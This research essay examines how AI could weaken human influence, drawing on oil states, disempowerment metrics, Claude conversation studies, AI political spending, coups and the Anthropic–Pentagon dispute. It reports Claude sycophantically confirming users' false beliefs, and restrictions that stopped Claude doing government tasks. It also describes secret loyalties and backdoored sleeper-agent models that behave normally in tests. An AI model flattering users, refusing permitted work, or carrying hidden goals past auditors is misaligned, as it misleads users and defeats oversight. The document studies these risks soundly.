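But rulers could conscript people without giving them much power. Prussia had conscription for a century before 1918, when it abolished a voting system that gave rich taxpayers' votes far more weight. The Soviet Union had millions of conscripts and no free elections.

Rights have also survived the end of conscription. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the people it no longer needed as soldiers. This is evidence against a strong version of the fourth link, in which rights disappear as soon as the need that produced them ends. The evidence is limited because both governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

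People can also gain rights because rulers fear them. The Swing riots, in which English farm labourers attacked threshing machines, took place between the parliamentary elections of 1830 and 1831. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the riots within ten kilometres of each English constituency and found that the few people who could vote were more likely to elect supporters of political reform where more riots had occurred nearby. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, though not to most of the labourers. Aidt and Peter Jensen found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries.

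Fear of revolt might therefore protect people even after their work has lost its value. Trammell and Patel similarly argue that the ability to do damage can be a source of power. But how much damage a crowd can do depends on whether soldiers and police will stop it.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns to overthrow governments, end occupations or win independence between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that soldiers are more likely to refuse orders when they face large peaceful crowds. In the Philippines in 1986, for example, troops would not fire on the civilians protecting mutinous officers, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled. Soldiers may also change sides because they see that a government is about to fall, so it is hard to tell how often their refusal caused the fall.

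The Shah of Iran spent much of his oil money on his military, but he still fell after oil workers went on strike in 1978 and the army declared itself neutral in February 1979. He could govern without his subjects' taxes, but he needed people to pump the oil and defend his government. Kulveit and colleagues worry that automated security forces would remove the last restraint on such governments, their need for people to defend them.

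Fear of revolt may also explain why some rulers of oil states treat their people well. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of about $8,000 per person, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers provide welfare when they face a credible threat, and the Sultan of Oman had spent his early years in power fighting a rebellion.

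Drago and Laine reply that a ruler could withdraw such benefits once the threat had passed, and that AI surveillance and drones might prevent revolts altogether. Oman's progress lasted long after the rebellion ended in the 1970s, which suggests that the withdrawal of benefits is a less immediate danger than they fear. Both rulers relied on human soldiers, so we can't use the comparison to judge whether AI could prevent revolts.

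### Why governments built schools

Oded Galor and Omer Moav argue that factory owners came to support public education because skilled workers made their capital more productive. They found that British members of Parliament from areas with skill-intensive industries were more likely to vote for the Education Act of 1902. If governments pay for schools mainly because industry needs skilled workers, AI that replaced those workers would remove the main reason for paying.

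Agustina Paglayan disputes this account. In *Education or Indoctrination?*, she found that primary schooling in Europe and Latin America tended to expand after civil wars. After Chile's 1859 civil war, the government expanded schooling in the provinces that had rebelled. She argues that the government aimed to teach obedience, not to reward the rebels or train workers.

Her earlier research also casts doubt on the idea that governments built schools because voters demanded them. In about three-quarters of the countries that became democracies, most children already had access to primary school before the transition. Democracy expanded schooling mainly where most children had lacked access.

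Both explanations could be right for different levels of education. A village school can cheaply teach reading and obedience together, but a government that wants engineers has to pay for universities. AI might then threaten higher education first, and a government that feared its people might keep primary schools open to control what children learn. Schools kept open for this reason would be poor evidence that the government still served its people.

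Education can also have political effects that rulers did not want. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. A government that did not need skilled workers could avoid that risk.

### Norway, Botswana and the Gulf

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press before it found oil in the late 1960s. Botswana was also democratic when it discovered large diamond deposits in 1967, and *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) reports that it suffered no democratic decline. Botswana's democracy scored well below Norway's at the time, so a country may not need institutions as strong as Norway's to cope with a windfall. The same party governed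 Botswana from independence in 1966 until it lost an election in 2024 and gave up power peacefully.

The Gulf's ruling families held power before the oil money arrived, and they still do. Between 80% and 90% of employed Kuwaiti and Emirati citizens work for the state. Many live comfortably, but have little power to change who rules them. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for much of its independence, but in 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution.

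Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested whether oil's effect on democracy depends on a country's earlier institutions. For each of 12 oil countries, they combined other countries into an artificial twin whose democracy had followed a similar path, then compared the two after the year when the country's oil discoveries peaked. Democracy was on average 8% lower in the oil countries than in their artificial twins, but countries that were already highly democratic, such as India and Colombia, were unharmed.

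This supports the idea that institutions protect people, though a dozen countries are too few to show how strong those institutions must be. It is also consistent with the rise in democracy that Andersen and colleagues found, because they started counting when production peaked, usually years after discovery.

Guyana is a more recent test. ExxonMobil found huge offshore oil deposits there in 2015, and the government's budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. In 2020 the ruling party refused for five months to accept that it had lost an election, until foreign governments and a regional court helped force the president out. Most of the politicians, officials and outside experts interviewed by Swenson and Schmoll traced the crisis mainly to weak commitment to democratic procedures and to distrust between communities and parties, not to oil. Swenson and Schmoll also blame an all-or-nothing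 contest for the presidency.

Since then, police spending has grown more slowly than the budget as a whole. In the 2025 election, a new party came second after promising that more of the oil money would reach ordinary people. Voters can evidently demand a share of a windfall they did not produce. Swenson and Schmoll also note that public employment barely grew, but their figures end in early 2021, before most of the money arrived. It is too soon to know how oil will affect Guyana.

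Norway shows that a democracy can manage a large windfall while it still needs its people's taxes and work. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, oil supplies only about 30% of its government's revenue. Norway's example therefore does not show that a democracy could manage a windfall from AI if it no longer needed its people's taxes or work.

### How AI income would differ from oil income

Oil income usually adds to what people produce, but AI could replace their production. If a government raises 100 in taxes from its people and earns another 40 from oil, its people supply 71% of its revenue. If it instead earns 120 from AI, and job losses cut those taxes to 20, its total revenue is the same but its people supply only 14%. Studies of oil states may therefore understate how independent of its citizens a government could become with AI.

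As Drago and Laine point out, AI could also do the work of the officials, soldiers and technicians that oil states still need. That makes the danger greater but harder to estimate, since nobody has observed a government that needed hardly anyone. The danger might grow steadily as governments depend less on people, or stay small until the last soldiers and officials become replaceable.

Other differences make AI less dangerous than oil. The United States, where many leading AI companies are based, is much richer than most oil states and was a democracy long before AI. Ross found that oil did less harm in rich countries, and Masi and Ricciuti found that it did none in strong democracies. An autocracy with a large AI industry, such as China, would have no such protection, and the oil evidence suggests that AI income would help its rulers stay in power.

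Who keeps the profits also matters. Andersen and Ross found little sign of a resource curse while foreign companies kept most of the oil money. Governments might struggle to tax AI companies, which can move profits and data centres between countries more easily than an oil company can move a well. Governments would then still need their citizens' taxes, but the companies would have more money to spend on influencing governments.

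Oil states sell mostly to foreigners, so they don't need their citizens as customers. AI companies also sell to people and firms at home. As long as those sales depend on ordinary people's spending, a government that taxes the profits has a reason to keep its people from becoming poor. That reason would weaken if AI companies sold mainly to one another, to governments and to the rich. Foreign buyers can also restrain a government, as the United States did to Guyana's president in 2020 by imposing travel bans. A country would be harder to pressure if other countries couldn't do without the AI it supplied.

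If only a few countries could tax AI, most governments would have no windfall. They might lose revenue as foreign AI replaced their workers, much as oil states lose revenue when a boom ends. The governments that Andersen and colleagues studied could turn to citizens who still had incomes to tax, but a government whose people could no longer earn much would have little to gain by bargaining with them, even if it badly needed money.

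## Observed shifts of decisions, culture and political money

Oil states suggest what may happen to people whom a government doesn't need, but they don't show whether AI has already begun to reduce people's influence. Employment records don't show this either, because someone can keep her job and still lose her say in what her employer does. Researchers have therefore begun to look for lost influence more directly.

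### What an index would count

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. This share is hard to measure because nobody pays AI a wage. Suppose a law firm spends $20 on computing to draft a contract with AI and bills the client $2,000. National accounts would record the $20 as the AI company's revenue and divide most of the rest between the firm's staff and its owners, even if AI wrote every clause. AI's share would be 1% if measured by cost but nearly 100% if measured by work done, and neither measure captures who decided what the contract should achieve.

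They would also count the major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the money it spends without supervision. But it can be hard to tell who made a decision. A manager who approves 99 of 100 AI recommendations may have checked them all, or may have stopped reading them. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, suggests sending overseers some recommendations they should reject and counting how many they approve. A commenter replied that this would mostly catch the failures testers expect, and would miss overseers who notice a problem but keep quiet for fear of liability. The post also warns that figures on AI adoption don't separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. For example, a programmer who lets AI write all her code may control more than before.

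For culture, the proposed measure is the share of widely consumed content that people mainly create. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, builds this into a Cultural Human Influence Index, which is a weighted average of four numbers:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

Production is the human share of popular works, measured by the attention they get. Selection is the share of decisions about what to distribute made by people rather than algorithms. Participation measures how much people interact with each other rather than with AI, and diversity compares the variety of AI output with that of human culture. The weights add up to 1.

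An average like this can hide a sharp fall in one component. With equal weights, a fall in selection from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers the index by only 0.1, and an equal rise in diversity would cancel it. Sahoo would therefore require a review whenever any one of the four components falls too far within a year. The index is a proposal for regulators, who would first have to agree on how to measure qualities such as the depth of a friendship.

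David Duvenaud told Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, was working with others on a broader effort, a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud called the problem very hard because it requires defining what it means for a group to want something and then working out what would have happened if it had wanted something else. For example, a government that cuts an unpopular tax may have planned to cut it anyway. Metaculus lists indexes on the spread of AI, readiness for AGI and threats to American democracy, but none under the name Duvenaud used. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose measuring how much power different groups have to shape AI. That could reveal a shift of power from users to developers, but not whether the developers still control what they build.

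### What people hand over in private conversations

The most detailed measurements so far are about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a disempowering conversation as one that makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values.

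One example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. AI might tell her the land is scrub when it shelters endangered species. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above wildlife. Or she might keep her own view but submit an AI-drafted public comment that doesn't express it.

Conversations rarely reveal what someone truly values, so the study mostly measured potential, meaning whether an exchange was of a kind that could do such damage. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, and a more capable one rated the rest. Asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, while handing over decisions in many areas of life counts as severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

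| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Claude sometimes agreed too readily with what users already suspected, for instance that their relatives or the intelligence services were stalking them. It seldom invented falsehoods itself.

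In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that seemed contrary to their values, such as sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

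The data on trends come from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The proportion with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain the increase. But the people who give ratings may have changed. As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer users complain about them, and personal conversations make up more of the remaining sample. This is weak evidence of a trend among all users.

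Users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others. Ratings were lower when users seemed to have acted against their values, but people who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly. Tom Davidson argues that customers would reward AI that helped them flourish, but he assumes they can tell when it does.

AI companies use such preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers are helpful, honest and harmless. They used 360 prompts designed to lead Claude to take over a user's judgement. Choosing the answers that the preference model rated highest did not much change how often answers were disempowering.

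The study covers one company's consumer chats, which one of the company's own models rated. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate conversation as severe still counts as a success. The reported rates of severe conversations are therefore rough.

The study also measures something narrower than gradual disempowerment. It would not count a citizen with no vote and no bargaining power as disempowered if she saw her situation accurately and acted on her values. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that if people working with AI outcompete people working without it, and what they produce reflects their values less well, more of the economy and culture will drift away from what people want. The conversations in the study can't test this hypothesis.

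### Courts and government offices

When a court or ministry relies on AI, its decisions affect people who never chose to use the system, so it matters who could overrule the system and whether they did.

In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew or replaced rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including quotations that didn't exist. They later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used Perplexity, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Both judges had full authority over the text but issued it with the errors, which a litigant without a lawyer might not have noticed.

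That year the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting group in the Trump administration, used AI to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the program read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, marked more than 2,000 contracts as dispensable and greatly overstated the value of some. Veterans Affairs said that its staff reviewed the recommendations, and at the time ProPublica could identify only about two dozen contracts on the list that had been cancelled. Staff evidently didn't follow the program automatically, but outsiders can't tell how carefully they checked the contracts they did cancel.

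A right to overrule AI is also less useful if using it costs money. Since January 2026, private companies working for Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, have used AI in six states to help decide whether certain treatments are necessary before Medicare pays for them. A clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. But the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves, so a clinician who overrules a recommended refusal may reduce her employer's income.

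Because official inquiries take years, one of the fullest records concerns older, much simpler software. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government calculated welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly across the year, with little human checking. A judge later found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that, before the scheme began, officials had received legal advice that it might be unlawful. Officials could have stopped the scheme at any time, but it ended only after recipients went to court. This is evidence against a strong version of the fourth link, since people with very little economic power used the law to defeat a government, although it took them four years.

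Some announcements overstate how much power has moved to AI. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, but the decree left Rama responsible for it.

Companies rarely have to publish how they reach their decisions, so there is less evidence about them. In the hiring trial by Jabarian and Henkel, AI conducted the interviews but human recruiters chose whom to hire. Recommendation software, by contrast, has for years selected what people see and hear, usually without anyone approving each choice.

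### Half the uploads but few of the listeners

In music, an index that counts production would give a very different result from one that counts attention. Deezer, a French streaming service, uses software to detect fully AI-generated tracks. Writing for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 of these tracks a day in October 2026, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. But they accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams.

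Even that share overstates how much people listened to AI tracks. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means someone had programs play the tracks to collect royalties. If the same proportion held in 2026, genuine listening to AI music would make up only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. New tracks also compete with decades of older music, so AI tracks could remain more than half of uploads for a long time before listening changed much.

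However, Deezer's figures are not a reliable guide to other services. It keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which probably reduces how often people play them. It also licenses its detection software to other companies, so it gains if the industry worries about the number of AI uploads.

Counting the people AI music reaches gives a third answer. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one AI track in their playlists. In a survey of other people, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two groups may differ, and a single AI track among a thousand songs is enough to count. But in an earlier blind test with two AI songs and one human one, 97% of people failed to tell them apart.

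People can't deliberately support human musicians if they don't know which ones are human. In the survey, 80% wanted labels on AI music. Deezer already labels it and, citing user demand, plans a setting that removes it from search results. This is an example of explicit influence in a market where customers can still leave for a competitor.

Deezer's remedy has a mixed effect on Sahoo's index. Its software protects the human share of production by automatically removing AI-generated tracks from recommendations, but this gives a machine another decision about what people hear.

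In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. This share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. They analysed 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the errors that AI detectors make.

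The figure was 11.6% on the few hundred domains that other important sites link to most, such as those of the Internet Archive and the European Union, and 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of hair salons and dog walkers. The two least connected groups accounted for nearly four-fifths of the overall increase. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which detected AI in roughly 9%, mostly in small local papers.

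Links are only a rough guide to what people read. The figures also include pages that people wrote themselves and asked AI to correct, which may involve no loss of influence. However, even pages that hardly anyone visits may affect how later models write, because AI companies train new models on text from the web.

### Does AI money buy political power?

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to use their money to win rules that favour more automation. AI companies have begun to spend on lobbying, and OpenAI's disclosed federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. These are small sums in Washington, where drug and medical product companies together spend more than $300 million a year.

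Election spending is larger and goes mainly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on a campaign as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. A rival network, Public First, supports regulation and has received money from Anthropic.

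Sledge tracked this spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to a summary of his analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of this, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written an AI regulation bill as a New York state legislator. He lost in June. His loss is consistent with money buying influence, but a single race with money on both sides can't show that he would otherwise have won. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

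The industry did worse in November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. But the results were a weak test of the groups' influence, because by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash.

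Election results are also a poor measure of political power. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might quietly drop a bill, and the results wouldn't show it. Sledge reports that the super PACs changed their tactics because of a backlash from both parties, so some politicians may instead have gained by opposing them. A better test would compare what happens to AI bills in states where the industry spends heavily and in similar states where it doesn't.

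None of these methods is new. In the 2024 elections, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry who lost his seat. In July 2025, Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. Kulveit and colleagues give the earlier example of tobacco companies, which for decades used their wealth to influence policy and public attitudes to smoking.

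The tobacco companies eventually lost much of that influence. American states sued them to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years. AI companies would be harder to restrain if governments depended on them for most of their revenue, because a state that won its case might damage its own budget.

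## Where the risks meet national security and civil liberties

Companies can use money from AI to influence governments, and governments can use AI against foreign enemies or their own people. The dangers of government use belong to two older fields, national security and civil liberties, which have their own laws, agencies and experts. Loss of human influence overlaps with both fields but differs in who is harmed, who is responsible and how fast it happens.

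| | Loss of human influence | National security | Civil liberties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Most people, perhaps eventually everyone | A state and the people it protects | Individuals, often critics, suspects and minorities |
| Who causes it | Firms and governments that adopt AI, often without meaning harm | Hostile states, terrorists, saboteurs | Usually people's own government, or companies working for it |
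| How | Institutions stop needing people | Attack, spying, sabotage | Surveillance, censorship, detention, unfair decisions |
| How fast | Years or decades | Minutes to years | Days for an arrest, years for a surveillance system |
| Who deals with it | Nobody as a whole; labour, tax, competition and election law cover parts | Armed forces, intelligence agencies, export controls | Constitutions, courts, data protection authorities, human rights treaties |

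If a citizen's vote counts for less because the government no longer needs her taxes, nobody has broken a law, so she can't sue as she could if the police tapped her phone illegally.

Each concern can arise without the others. In 2006 and 2007 the US National Security Agency was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls, while unemployment was below 5% and voters could still change the government. British coal mining employed more than a million people around 1920 and almost nobody a century later, yet miners and their families kept their votes and legal rights. Hong Kong in the 1980s was safe and prosperous, with independent courts and a lively press, but the British government chose its governor.

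### Coups without soldiers

Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, so anyone planning a coup has to find enough who will obey. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle.

A head of state could order military AI that obeys him even when his instructions are illegal. Someone inside an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, training it to serve him but behave normally in tests. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and an army might unknowingly buy one. A small group could also have exclusive access to the best AI. If AI did most AI research, one company might get months ahead of everyone else and give a handful of people the equivalent of millions of hackers, strategists and weapons designers.

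A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. Suppose each recruit has a 1% chance of revealing it. A plot that needs 1,000 soldiers will almost certainly leak, but one that needs 50 people has a 60% chance of staying secret.

Researchers have shown that hidden behaviour of this kind is possible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Auditors can sometimes detect such problems. In 2025 another group at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings or training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could examine neither, failed. An army that rents a model from a supplier might also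 lack that access.

There are good reasons to think such a coup is still some way off. Armies consist mostly of people, coups have been rare in rich democracies, and rival agencies, companies and countries would have AI too. Seizing a capital is also easier than governing a country. In March 1920 rebel troops took Berlin and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Civil servants refused to work for him, a general strike shut down the city, and he gave up after four days. Automated weapons alone would not have saved Kapp, because he still needed people to run the trains, waterworks and ministries, but AI that could do those jobs might have. Economic displacement could therefore make a coup easier to sustain, even if it played no part in starting it.

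Military AI could also make coups harder, because a system that reliably refused illegal orders would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. Davidson and his co-authors recommend writing such refusals into the rules that developers train their models to follow and into developers' contracts with governments. They also want outsiders to check models for secret loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most powerful systems. These measures would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, in which an army might legally replace its soldiers one unit at a time without anyone planning a coup.

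### Surveillance with fewer watchers

Watching a whole population used to take a lot of people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 residents, and even more informants. Software that recognises faces and reads messages could do much of their work, so a government would have fewer people to pay and keep loyal.

The best evidence on whether this helps governments stay in control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, combined almost three million government purchasing contracts with records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras, usually within the next quarter.

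It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because places that expect more unrest may buy more cameras. Beraja and his co-authors therefore used the weather, since people protest more on fine days. They found that good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in places that hadn't. This is fairly good evidence that the technology suppressed protest, though places that buy cameras may also have more police or stricter officials.

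The companies with government contracts also gained, going on to produce about 49% more software, including products for ordinary customers. Repression often has an economic cost, which gives rulers a reason to limit it, but in this case it seems to have helped an industry grow.

All this supports the fourth link, in which institutions respond less to people, because a ruler who can easily prevent protest has less reason to avoid provoking it. But the control isn't complete. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against strict Covid rules despite the cameras. Police later used phone data and facial recognition to trace some of them, but the government dropped most of the rules within weeks. The spread of the virus and the state of the economy probably influenced that decision too.

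### Rivalry between states

Competition between countries could speed up the second link, in which firms and states replace people. A country may automate its army because it fears that its enemy will do so first, even if both would prefer to keep people in charge. The war in Ukraine has already created pressure to automate, because jamming can cut the radio connection between a drone and its pilot. Both sides have worked on drones that can finish an attack without the pilot.

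Ukraine still needs large numbers of soldiers to fight, even though drones have changed what those soldiers do. In 2024 it made more than a million drones, but it also lowered the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25.

In the First World War, rivalry between countries increased the influence of ordinary people because armies needed millions of them. A war fought mainly with machines could have the opposite effect, since governments would compete for chips, energy and engineers instead.

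Rivals can also agree on limits. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was fairly easy to agree on, because neither country wanted to give up that control and deciding a few seconds sooner would bring little advantage. Limits on drones or cyberattacks would be harder to agree on, because speed matters more and cheating is easier to hide.

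### Would unemployment cause unrest?

Security analysts have written much more about AI weapons than about lost jobs. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, list decisive new weapons, shifts in national power, amateurs who could build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems with agency of their own, and instability between states. The list doesn't include unemployment, but in discussing AI with agency, Mitre and Predd warn that people could lose their own agency as they come to rely on systems they don't fully understand. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar concern.

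Displacement fits more easily into another strand of RAND's work. In *The Societal Foundations of National Competitiveness* (2022), Michael Mazarr and colleagues identified seven qualities of successful nations, including widely shared opportunity. On that view, a country that shut most of its people out of good work would become weaker. This gives a government a reason to look after its people, but only while they contribute to national strength. If AI supplied most of that strength, the government would have much less reason to do so, just as Drago and Laine expect governments to have less financial reason to pay for schools.

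Mass unemployment could also be dangerous if it led to violence. Labourers smashed threshing machines in 1830, but modern evidence that unemployment leads to violence is less clear. In *Do Working Men Rebel?* (2011), Eli Berman, Michael Callen, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro compared districts of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines, and found that places with more unemployment did not have more insurgent attacks and, if anything, had fewer. This may be because checkpoints and raids reduce both violence and jobs, or because poor people are more willing to sell information to the government.

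Cuts in public spending are more clearly linked to unrest. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth studied Europe from 1919 to 2008 and found more riots, demonstrations and other unrest after governments cut spending. This suggests that the public response to displacement would depend partly on what governments did for people who lost work.

A government that saw unemployed people mainly as a source of disorder might increase payments to them or watch them more closely. Either might prevent unrest, but only the payments would make those people better off, and neither would give them more influence.

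### Anthropic's two exceptions

In 2026 all three concerns arose in a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began.

Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department's terms allowed uses that Anthropic's ordinary terms forbade, such as some offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, as Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. In July 2025, with the limits in place, the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

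That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a risk to the department's supply chain or use a wartime production law to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

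The department denied wanting to do either of the things that Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He said it also did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". In its statement refusing the demand, Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

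Even if neither side wanted these uses, their failure to agree is understandable, because a promise to obey the law protects people only as well as the law does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, US agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. AI could use those records to compile a file on everyone, whereas an analyst has time to study only a few people's movements. Many people would call that mass surveillance, even if each purchase was legal.

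US law on autonomous weapons is also looser than Parnell's statement might suggest. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. Anthropic objected partly because it thought Claude could not yet do this work reliably.

The department's main worry was that a supplier might interfere in a military operation. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation. Media reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) identified it as the raid that captured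 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

Michael's worry was reasonable, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. This is a good reason to set clear limits or choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to punish the company.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. In early March the department declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts.

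The law at issue in California concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. No law allowed Hegseth to order contractors to boycott it. Lin pointed to actions that didn't fit a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he declared it a threat, and the day after the formal decision Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction, but the department remained free to choose another supplier.

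A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of the three judges upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude. They accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives didn't matter. They also rejected its free speech claim. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the judges reasoned that Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years without trouble and that the department acted only when the company refused a contract term.

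The courts also disagreed about the technology. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't change or switch off a model once the department is running it, and that the department tests each new version before use. The majority in Washington replied that the department will need new versions, and that Anthropic decides how to train them. It added that the company's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. In the one such case that Lin discussed, a public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

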